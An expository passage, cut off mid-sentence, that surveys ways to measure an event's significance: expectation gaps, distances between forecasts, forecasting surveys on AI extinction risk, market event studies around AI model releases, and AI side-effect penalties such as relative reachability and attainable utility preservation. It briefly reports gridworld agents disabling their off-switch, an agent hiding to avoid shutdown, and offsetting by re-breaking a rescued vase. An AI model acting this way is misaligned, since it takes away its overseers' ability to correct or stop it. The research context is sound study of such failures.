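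The formula is tidy, but it leaves out the mean. In the earlier table, the studies that move the mean to 5 and to 3 both score 0.69, because both halve the standard deviation. The lawn-sign scores depend only on the standard errors, so they would be just as high if the signs had been found to win 20 points of the vote. That makes the score hard to accept as a measure of how much the news mattered. A study that makes people less certain also gets a negative score, even if it corrects a serious mistake.

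Mikhaeil and Green think Lindley's measure suits an oracle who knows the biases of every study and so always moves towards the truth. Real researchers sometimes discover that a whole literature was wrong. If a community changes its mind and then changes it back, Lindley's measure adds up to zero, while the Wasserstein-2 distance counts both changes. Lindley's measure does correspond to one narrow goal, that of someone who has to report a probability distribution and whose reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth.

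### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored possible future events by how much they would change a forecast on one larger question. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), that question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. They asked each to name events, at least 10 per cent likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the extinction risk. From the answers they wrote 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all of them, then more careful ones on a selection. Eleven experts also judged some of the selected questions.

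Let U be the extinction and X an event such as "AI developers shut down an expensive system after it tries to gain power". Each person gave probabilities for U, for X and for U given X, which together fix the probability of U given not-X. The score is the value of information

P(X) × D(P(U|X), P(U)) + P(not-X) × D(P(U|not-X), P(U)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change of probability from p to q, it is

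D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by its maximum, the value of learning whether U itself will happen. Without this step, someone who thought extinction very unlikely would give every question a tiny score.

The highest-scoring question about events before 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of voting, banking, housing or the internet. Its average score among superforecasters was 3.55 per cent of the maximum, mostly because of one person, who scored it at 25 per cent. That person gave the event a probability of only 0.5 per cent, but said it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5 per cent.

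This respondent's answers show how the score differs from the expectation gap. For the goal of avoiding extinction, the size of the gap is about 10 percentage points. If the respondent had thought the event a hundred times less likely, but had not changed their estimates of the chance of extinction with and without it, the gap would stay the same and the score would fall from 25 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The drop in the score suits McCaslin and colleagues, who are looking for questions worth asking in advance.

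On average, the questions about events before 2030 scored nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). Questions about 2050 to 2070 scored eleven times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the websites' questions weren't selected to be informative, and that people often forecast events because they matter in themselves. A presidential election, for example, can be very important but reveal little about extinction.

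Even with only one goal, the two groups disagreed about which events mattered. The experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8 per cent on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25 per cent. One question was whether the world would reach 2070 without any AI system that is both highly capable and *aligned*, meaning that it does what people intend. The experts ranked it first of 13, at 14.7 per cent of the maximum, while the superforecasters gave it 0.4 per cent. The event raised the experts' estimates of the risk, multiplying them by 1.5 on average, but lowered the superforecasters', multiplying them by 0.8, perhaps because the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody would have built such capable AI at all.

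These numbers are not very reliable. No question scored significantly higher than any other within either group, and forecasters often gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction between the main survey and a later one. The researchers also didn't ask for events that would cause extinction, so an event could score highly as evidence just by being a symptom of fast progress in AI.

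### Using betting prices instead of stated beliefs

People may not know how a piece of news would change their minds, so later work measures how beliefs actually changed. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write questions whose answers should help predict a larger event. They took 293 larger events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. When the answer to a model's question became known, they used the same divergence D to compare the average price of the bet on the larger event in the 24 hours before with the average in the 24 hours after.

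A market shows only how the price changed after the answer that came true. If police arrest a suspect, nobody sees what the price would have been if they hadn't. Dai and colleagues therefore can't calculate the value of any one question. But if prices are sensible estimates, the divergences over many questions average out to the value of information, so Dai and colleagues report an average for each model.

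The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, and the moment of the largest price change, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The test needed events that had already finished but that the models hadn't seen in training, so it excluded the strongest models available today, which are newer. Models shouldn't be expected to reach 0.129, because it includes surprises that nobody could have asked about and price changes that were only noise.

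The timing of news affects how much it moves a market. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits because bettors already expected them, so the small movement doesn't mean that charging the suspects was trivial.

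### Reading news from share prices

Economists had been measuring news by its effect on prices long before this. In an *event study*, they estimate how much a share would have risen or fallen on a given day without the event, and subtract this from what it did. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) uses the method to study company reports, and defines the "normal" return as the one investors would have received if the event hadn't occurred. A common way to estimate it is the *market model*, in which a share's daily return r depends on the return of the whole market, rₘ:

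abnormal return = r − (α + β × rₘ).

Economists estimate the constants α and β from returns in an earlier period. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for example, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 days before the event. Suppose a shipping company in the harbour town has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day the council approves the canal, the market rises 1 per cent and the company's shares rise 5 per cent. The abnormal return is 5 − 1.2, or 3.8 per cent. Economists usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it.

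Approval changes investors' expectations, like the merchant's, only as far as it surprises them, so the abnormal return differs from the expectation gap. Suppose the company is worth 150 with the canal and 100 without it. If investors were 90 per cent sure of the canal, the shares were already worth 145, so approval raises them by only 5, although the gap is 50. An economist who knew how sure investors had been, perhaps from a betting market, could calculate the gap. Without that information, a small reaction could mean either that the event was unimportant or that everyone expected it.

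An event study includes only the goals of investors, weighted by money. If the canal ruined fishermen who own no shares and work for no listed company, the study would not measure their losses or any harm to the herons.

Treating each company's shareholders as having a separate goal stops gains and losses from cancelling out. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) gives an exploratory example from February 2026, when news about AI agents hit some groups of companies much harder than others, with the sharpest falls among firms whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure by about 1.1 percentage points in the three days around 29 releases of leading AI models, and by 0.3 points around 36 releases by other developers. These comparisons show which shareholders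 gained relative to others, but not whether investors as a whole expected to be better off.

The largest abnormal return in such data, ignoring sign, is a noisy estimate of the importance measure. If 1,000 shares each have random daily movements with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the largest movement will be about 7 per cent even on a day when nothing happens. An average over shares or over many similar events is much less sensitive to noise, which is probably why economists prefer it, but it lacks the protection that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted from the maximum.

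### Bond yields and AI model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study the yields on US government bonds, the annual returns buyers can expect if they hold the bonds to the end. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A government bond makes fixed payments whatever happens to particular AI companies, so its price mainly reflects how much people value money in the future compared with money now.

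On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bond maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the releases that moved it earlier.

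The fall in yields is surprising. Yields should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, because they have less reason to save, or if they fear that AI will kill everyone, because they wouldn't live to use their savings. On a simple economic model, the fall means that the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, in which growth can be rising. For example, AI might shift wealth to rich people who save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

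The most serious problem with using bond yields to measure significance is that abundance and extinction push yields the same way, even though almost any family of human goals would separate these two outcomes more sharply than any others. If a release made one more likely and the other less likely by the right amounts, yields wouldn't move at all.

The result also depends on which events are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The effect across all releases combined was close to zero, so an economist who had started with the combined list might have concluded that investors didn't care about AI releases.

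Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's later result. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if the opposite movements are real, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI rather than to how capable it is. Other news around the same dates could also have caused the movements. With a few dozen releases, many close together, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

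## Comparison with distances between states of the world

Share prices and bond yields reflect only what investors care about. An alternative is to measure how consequential an event is by how much the world after it differs from the world as it would have been otherwise, without referring to anyone's goals. Most such comparisons are still importance measures for some particular family of goals, so choosing a comparison also means choosing whose goals to count.

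### A very long list of variables

Besides the importance measure, Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing each world by the values of millions or billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had suggested others, such as the price of tickets to travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every variable, after some sensible rounding. No complete world is possible both with X and without it, but a combination of values usually is, so we can compare its probability in the two cases. If v stands for a combination of values, the measure is

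R = max |P(v|X) − P(v|not-X)|,

where the maximum runs over all combinations. If the only variable is the condition of the harbour's trade, the canal scores 0.3, because that is how much it changes the probability of a boom or a collapse.

This is the importance measure for a family of all-or-nothing goals, each satisfied by exactly one combination of values. The birdwatcher has such a goal, since only a collapse would satisfy it, but either a boom or growth would satisfy the merchant, which is why the canal scores 0.3 here instead of 0.4.

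The formula works badly with long lists. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables, and X raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 for every one of them. This is a broad change, but each combination of 100 answers is so improbable that X changes its probability by less than 10⁻²². With billions of variables, only an event that made one particular combination fairly likely could get a high score. A canal wouldn't do that, but an AI system that had seized control of everything on the list might.

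In 2012, Armstrong had instead added up the differences over all combinations. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which is nearly 0.7 for the 100 variables and above 0.99 for 1,000 such variables. With long lists of variables, events therefore tend to get nearly equal scores, now at the top of the scale instead of the bottom.

A compromise is to compare each variable separately and take the largest difference, which is 0.1 however long the list is. Each corresponding goal concerns a single variable, so this version misses changes in how variables depend on each other. For example, merging ten banks' safety funds might leave each bank's chance of failing at 1 per cent, but mean that the banks would all fail together instead of separately.

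Naiff and Goel restate the proposal using the values of the variables instead of their probabilities. They take the largest difference in any variable between the world with the action and the world without it, then average over the possible outcomes. Because this version takes differences before averaging, it gives a substantial score to a butterfly that only replaces next year's air pressure in Dhaka with another random draw from the same distribution, as with the sneeze and the hurricane. It also needs a common scale for air pressure and share prices.

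### How a distance stands for a family of goals

Comparing only probabilities ignores how different the outcomes are from each other. The Wasserstein-1 distance accounts for this by considering how far probability must move between outcomes to turn one forecast into the other. It depends on the smallest possible total of the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Mikhaeil and Green's Wasserstein-2 distance is similar but uses the distance squared.

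Suppose the four conditions of trade lie on a line, one step apart. To turn the forecast without the canal into the forecast with it, we can move 0.3 of the probability three steps, from collapse to boom, and 0.1 one step, from decline to growth. Multiplying each amount by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, the smallest possible total.

A theorem called *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* connects this cost to goals. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, use it to train image generators. In the notation of the importance measure, it is

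W₁ = max [E(u|X) − E(u|not-X)],

where u can be any goal whose utility changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. One half of the theorem is easy to see. Moving some probability over a distance d can change the expected utility of such a goal by at most that probability times d, so no gap can exceed the cost of any plan. The harder half is that some goal has a gap equal to the cost of the cheapest plan.

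For the harbour, that goal is the port authority's, rescaled to give the four conditions utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its expected utility is 2 with the canal and 1 without it. If all four conditions were equally far from one another, the Wasserstein distance would equal the total variation distance, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* notes. The merchant's gap of 0.4 would then set the score, so the choice of distance also determines which goal's gap is used.

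Suppose the canal and the surveyor's forecast stay the same, but we put collapse ten steps beyond decline because a dead port would ruin the town. Moving 0.3 from collapse to boom then takes twelve steps, and the total rises to 3.6 + 0.1 = 3.7. The goal with the largest gap now has utilities of 12, 11, 10 and 0.

Changing the distances can also reverse a ranking. The lighthouse moved a probability of 0.3 from growth to boom, and the sea wall moved 0.2 from collapse to decline. If each of these moves is one step, the lighthouse scores 0.3 and the sea wall 0.2. If collapse is ten steps from decline, the lighthouse still scores 0.3 but the sea wall scores 2.0. The choice between one step and ten depends on how bad we think a collapse would be, not on any physical fact about the harbour, so the distance scale includes a value judgement.

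A distance is still a convenient way to specify a family of goals, because it limits the influence of trivial goals without a rule to exclude them. Suppose we decide that a world with the canal in the clerk's ledger is only 0.001 away from an otherwise identical world without the entry. A goal that depends only on the ledger can then have a gap of at most 0.001. The species of Armstrong's garden plant could get a low score in the same way, provided we decide that worlds with a rose are close to worlds with a fern.

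### Why divergences fail

Information theory offers ways to compare forecasts that need no distance between outcomes. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(w|X) × ln[P(w|X) / P(w|not-X)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes w. For the four conditions of trade, it is 0.46. Suppose we also include the ledger, in which the clerk makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If the mistakes have nothing to do with trade, the ledger adds 4.50, about ten times as much as the whole future of the port. A clerk who made one mistake in a million would add 13.8, and there is no upper limit as the mistakes become rarer.

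When we compare complete worlds, the divergence is infinite for every event. If X is the event that a canal is built, for example, worlds that contain the canal have zero probability given not-X, so the formula divides by zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that a bounded divergence might do better. One candidate is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of the two forecasts with their average. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that it can't exceed ln 2, or one bit. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that it reaches its maximum when the distributions don't overlap. Worlds with X never overlap with worlds without it, so every event would score one bit. If the forecasts cover only the condition of trade, the canal scores 0.15 bits, the same as its average reduction in entropy, because the two quantities are always equal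 at even odds.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate what the Wasserstein distance adds with two parallel lines and a distribution spread evenly along each. If there is any gap between the lines, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum and the total variation distance is 1. Of these four measures, only the Wasserstein distance changes as the lines move closer together, because it equals the gap between them. The Wasserstein distance can likewise be small for a garden plant and large for a war, if worlds with different plants are close together and worlds with and without the war are far apart.

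Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, the total variation distance is the only divergence in this class that is also the largest difference in expectations over some family of functions. So no choice of goals would let us express the other divergences this way.

### Moving planets and losing keys

The most obvious way to define a distance between states of the world without using human values is to measure physical change, such as how far matter moves. Armstrong (2021) gives a counterexample in *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*. An AI system realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years as a result. Killing all humans would be a trivial impact compared with the mass this displaces.

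The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all living people together have a mass of about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms. If we multiply mass by distance, moving the Earth one millimetre counts as much as moving every living person about 12 million kilometres, roughly thirty times the distance to the Moon. Naiff and Goel add that tracking only large objects instead of atoms doesn't help, because planets are large objects too.

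A physical distance also depends on a theory of physics. *Low impact* considers adding up the expected movements of all atoms, and points out that the total might drop to zero if an AI decided that there are no atoms, only quarks. The distance would have to remain applicable each time the AI changed its description of the world.

Turner's first post on impact, *Worrying about the Vase*, lists more problems with measuring the movement of particles. Random effects all over the universe would dominate the total. The measure would also penalise an AI equally for breaking a vase and for saving one that was about to break. Treating the two equally is a problem for a penalty but not for a measure of significance, because breaking the vase and saving it make equally large differences, in opposite directions.

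Turner later rejected measuring impact by distances between world states in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Jumbling stars that we could never reach would change the state of the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to us. Losing one's keys or failing a critical test can feel like a disaster, even though it changes the world very little. Turner also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then with their usual knowledge. The bonus should feel equally important in both cases, which suggests that our sense of impact doesn't rest on a detailed description of the world. On Turner's view, we want to preserve objects because of what they mean to us, and an event has impact when it changes our ability to get what we want.

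One reader questioned whether jumbling the stars is a huge change. A useful agent doesn't store a full description of the universe, and its own picture of the world might already give people much more weight than air molecules. Measuring change within that picture would then give sensible results without extra work. This isn't guaranteed, because an astronomer's picture of the world could be full of unreachable stars, and a state distance based on it would count them.

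Turner's examples seem decisive against physical distances. They are weaker against a Wasserstein distance whose scale reflects what people care about, since it could give unreachable stars almost no weight. But such a distance is no longer an alternative to choosing goals. Turner's own theory is also not sharply distinct from the use of distances, since *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, shows that differences in attainable utility over many goals define a distance between states.

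### Whether well-chosen variables need a theory of value

Armstrong and Levinstein reply to the charge that they must first decide what matters by saying that their variables don't have to be valuable in themselves, or even precisely defined. For example, the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers could mean the signal on one particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but we could still compare the probabilities of its signals with and without X. They hope that any large change would disturb at least some of the billions of variables.

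Naiff and Goel support part of this reply. If the Moon disappeared, we would say the impact was high even if we didn't care about the Moon itself, because its disappearance would affect things we do care about. So a variable can be a useful indicator without being a goal. They also think that people agree more about the size of an effect than about its value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact. Where people disagree about size, we could take the highest estimate.

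Indicators can change when nothing important does. Suppose a government replaces its currency with a new one worth ten times as much. Every share price, wage and bill falls by nine tenths, but people can buy just what they could before. A list full of prices would make this look like an upheaval. Adding more variables makes it less likely that we miss an important event, but more likely that we exaggerate a trivial one. Missing an important event is much the worse error for someone trying to contain a dangerous AI, so a long list makes sense for Armstrong and Levinstein's purpose, but both errors matter for a definition of significance.

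The list can also miss things such as the destruction of a village, which might not noticeably change any national statistic. Adding variables for every village would mean deciding that villages matter. Armstrong acknowledged in 2012 that a list might group together worlds we would find very different, or separate worlds we consider virtually identical. In a 2021 post, he went further and argued that human values define which impacts are "large". In the discussion, he gave the example of the same weather arriving six days later, which would change the air pressure in Dhaka at almost every moment but leave people mostly indifferent.

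Victoria Krakovna, who has designed several measures of side effects, reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Krakovna thought a measure probably could not be both useful and independent of values, and credited the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah. But a commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post thought this was a weak conclusion, because depending on some human values is very different from requiring all of them. That seems right, since choosing a list of variables requires a rough judgement about which parts of the world are worth watching, but no ranking of better and worse outcomes.

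### When a state distance is more practical

A state distance works best in a narrow setting, where people already agree on which differences count. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built one for a computer game that tests AI agents. The agent moves around a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It has to create some patterns and remove others, and a careless agent will also destroy harmless green patterns nearby.

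To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run each level with and without the agent and average 1,000 successive states from each run. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between the average densities of cells. Averaging prevents random movement from looking like a large effect. Two runs of a random level without the agent still differ by roughly 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells, but the difference shrinks with larger samples.

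The distance depends on several human choices. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the distance, moving it ten squares adds 0.96, and creating or destroying a cell adds 1. The safety score counts only the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley call their measure "somewhat ad hoc", but it suits a game whose designers know exactly what they want the agent to leave alone. The agents they trained did well at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. The measure could detect these effects without a model of what the agents or anyone else wanted.

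State distances are also easier to estimate from simulations. Suppose three simulations of the harbour with the canal give trade volumes of 10.2, 11.5 and 12.9, and three without it give 8.1, 9.7 and 10.9. The total variation distance between the samples is 1 because no two volumes are identical. It would also be 1 if the canal had no effect and the volumes differed only by chance. The Wasserstein distance is about 2.0, which we find by pairing the volumes in order of size and averaging the differences. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples in this way approaches the true distance as the samples grow, while the corresponding estimate of total variation need not.

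The result depends on when the states are compared. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) penalise an agent at each step for the change in its distance from a reference state. If we ignore discounting, distances of 0, 3, 5 and 1 produce changes of +3, +2 and −4, which add up to 1, the final distance. They prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In their tests on simple grids, these penalties prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks. This is sensible for a robot that has to open a door and close it again, but less suitable for history, because a war would score almost nothing if its survivors rebuilt every town and the population recovered. To count the war's victims, we would have to compare whole histories instead of final states, and decide how far apart two histories are when they differ in who suffered.

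## Comparison with measures of power

The expectation gap and the distances between states both compare what would happen with and without an event. Some researchers instead consider what an agent *could* make happen. They count an event as consequential if it changes how well the agent could achieve various goals, even goals it never pursues.

Suppose someone receives a code that controls 100 units of resources, and the probability that they will ever use it is 0.01. For a goal that counts the units used, the expectation gap is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The attainable utility, which is what the person could expect if they pursued the goal, rises by 100.

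Both numbers are useful, for different purposes. A banker forecasting next year's spending needs the 1. Someone deciding whether to give such codes to strangers should probably look at the 100, because the strangers' intentions are hard to judge and may change. But the 100 can overstate the effect. Attainable utility rises by 100 for the goal of funding schools and by 100 for the goal of buying yachts, although the holder has only 100 units to spend across both.

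For the canal, the expectation gap can be the larger of the two. Suppose the town council could raise the chance of good trade to 0.8 with the canal, or 0.6 without it, by devoting its whole budget to trade. It could also make trade collapse, with or without the canal, by blocking the harbour mouth.

| Goal | Expectation gap | Attainable with the canal | Attainable without it | Change in attainable utility |
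|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Birdwatcher | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A determined council could make up for much of the canal's absence, so the merchant's attainable utility changes by only 0.2. The birdwatcher's doesn't change, because ruining a port is easy with or without a canal.

The measures differ most for a disaster that nobody can influence. Suppose a star explodes and kills the inhabitants of a distant planet, which people on Earth can neither help nor observe. For the goal that the inhabitants survive, the gap is −1. Attainable utility for that goal also falls by 1, since the goal can no longer be met, whatever an agent does. But Turner's goals depend on what an agent observes, and the explosion doesn't change the attainable utility for any of them. We could also isolate ability by subtracting the utility the agent would get by doing nothing. For the goal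 that the inhabitants survive, that difference is zero both before and after the explosion, because the agent can never improve their chances.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

Researchers developed these measures for the same purpose as Armstrong and Levinstein, to stop AI systems from causing needless side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the idea that breaking a vase is worse than moving it because nobody can undo the break. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

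R(x; y) = max E(γᴺ),

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If it is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the present state and s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison. This is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Its defect is that every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at all the states the agent could have reached from the baseline, and average the losses:

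relative reachability = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all n states y. If an action makes one state in four permanently unreachable and γ is 1, the penalty is 1/4.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with arbitrary goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. For the i-th auxiliary goal, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

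Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the goals don't matter as long as all of them use the same one, then multiply by a weight λ and subtract the result from the reward for the task.

Suppose an agent could attain 10, 6 and 4 for three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after pushing a crate into a corner. The sizes of the changes add up to 4, which is a fifth of the original total of 20. With the weight of 0.67 used in their experiments, the penalty is about 0.13. If the task has a reward of 1 and going around the crate takes two more steps, the delay lowers the discounted reward by less than 0.01 at their discount factor of 0.996, so the agent does better by going around.

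Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures have the form

Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ(s) is the best result the agent could achieve for x from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which changes count. For relative reachability, the sources of value are states and f counts only losses. For attainable utility, the sources are goals and f ignores the sign of the change. To turn this into the importance measure without background facts, we would replace each best possible result with the expected result and the weighted sum with a maximum.

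Ignoring the sign of a change makes sense for a measure of significance, because an event that gives someone enormous new abilities is consequential. Turner and colleagues ignored the sign for a different reason. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down could hide to avoid this. Hiding would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

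### Choosing the baseline

The importance measure compares X with not-X, and these measures also need something to compare the present with. Using the *starting state*, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a simulated sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt. For history, the same baseline would credit a canal with every change in the town after the digging began.

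The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world in which nobody switches the AI on. An agent penalized for departing from this baseline has no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can have a reason to undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase will fall off a belt and break, and the agent receives a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent can avoid this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

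The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back on the belt counts as a new change. The equivalent for history is to score each event separately. A war and the rebuilding after it would both get high scores, even if the rebuilding restored the towns to how they were before the war.

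An action's effects may come later, though. Putting a vase on the belt changes little at first, and by the time the vase breaks, the method is evaluating a later action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures for each action, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "keep following the road" as the baseline, but they think such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. The importance measure has a similar difficulty with defining not-X, since the town might have built a railway if it hadn't built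 a canal.

### Experiments with randomly generated goals

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in 2019 on five *gridworlds*, simple games on a small grid of squares. In Options, the agent could take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay for good. In Damage, the shortcut meant running into a person. In Correction, the agent could disable its off-switch. In Offset, the agent had a vase to rescue from a conveyor belt, and in Interference, it could block a pallet on its way to someone. Completing the task earned 1 point and causing the side effect lost 2, but the agents were not told about the penalty.

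By default, there were 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
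| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents in the last row predicted the effects of each action several steps ahead. A simpler version that compared only the next step failed in Correction. An agent that does nothing at the first step has another chance to disable the switch, so it could still survive if survival were its goal. Disabling the switch at once therefore changes attainable utility for that goal by only 1. The change is 250 if the comparison is with actually being off.

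Relative reachability scored worse here mainly because of its baseline and because it counted only losses. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. The simple penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed with every baseline in a task much like Options. The agent had to move the crate irreversibly either way, so the penalty gave it no reason to choose the less harmful way.

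Turner and colleagues needed only about five random goals to prevent the side effect in Options. They took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will probably also stay able to do what its designers really wanted.

A handful of random goals was enough here, even though random goals gave almost no information when we averaged expectation gaps over complete worlds. One reason is that losing an option can lower attainable utility, the best available result, but can never raise it. If a storm closes one of the two ports a ship could use, expected utility may rise or fall, because a random goal is as likely to favour the open port as the closed one. The gridworlds also had only dozens of states, far fewer than the possible arrangements of air molecules in a real room.

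Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, the game in which Wainwright and Eckersley scored agents by how much they disturbed green patterns. Its levels have billions of possible states, too many to draw a random reward for each. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make this number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, then 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

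The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

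A penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than the attainable utility penalty in two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but it reduced the reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

These results support using attainable utility with few goals, but less strongly than the phrase "a single random goal" suggests. The network had learned to summarise the differences between the scenes the agent saw, so the goal wasn't a random draw from all possible goals. When the researchers used a random combination of pixel values instead, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the last task but only slightly in the others. Using more than two auxiliary goals made the results worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Later work kept the form of the penalty but changed its inputs. *Calibrating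 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies it to AI agents that write code, using other models' scores instead of attainable utilities.

### Averaging over goals and counting options

Instead of measuring changes for each goal, we can first give each state a single score for how much power it offers, and then compare the scores. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea, is

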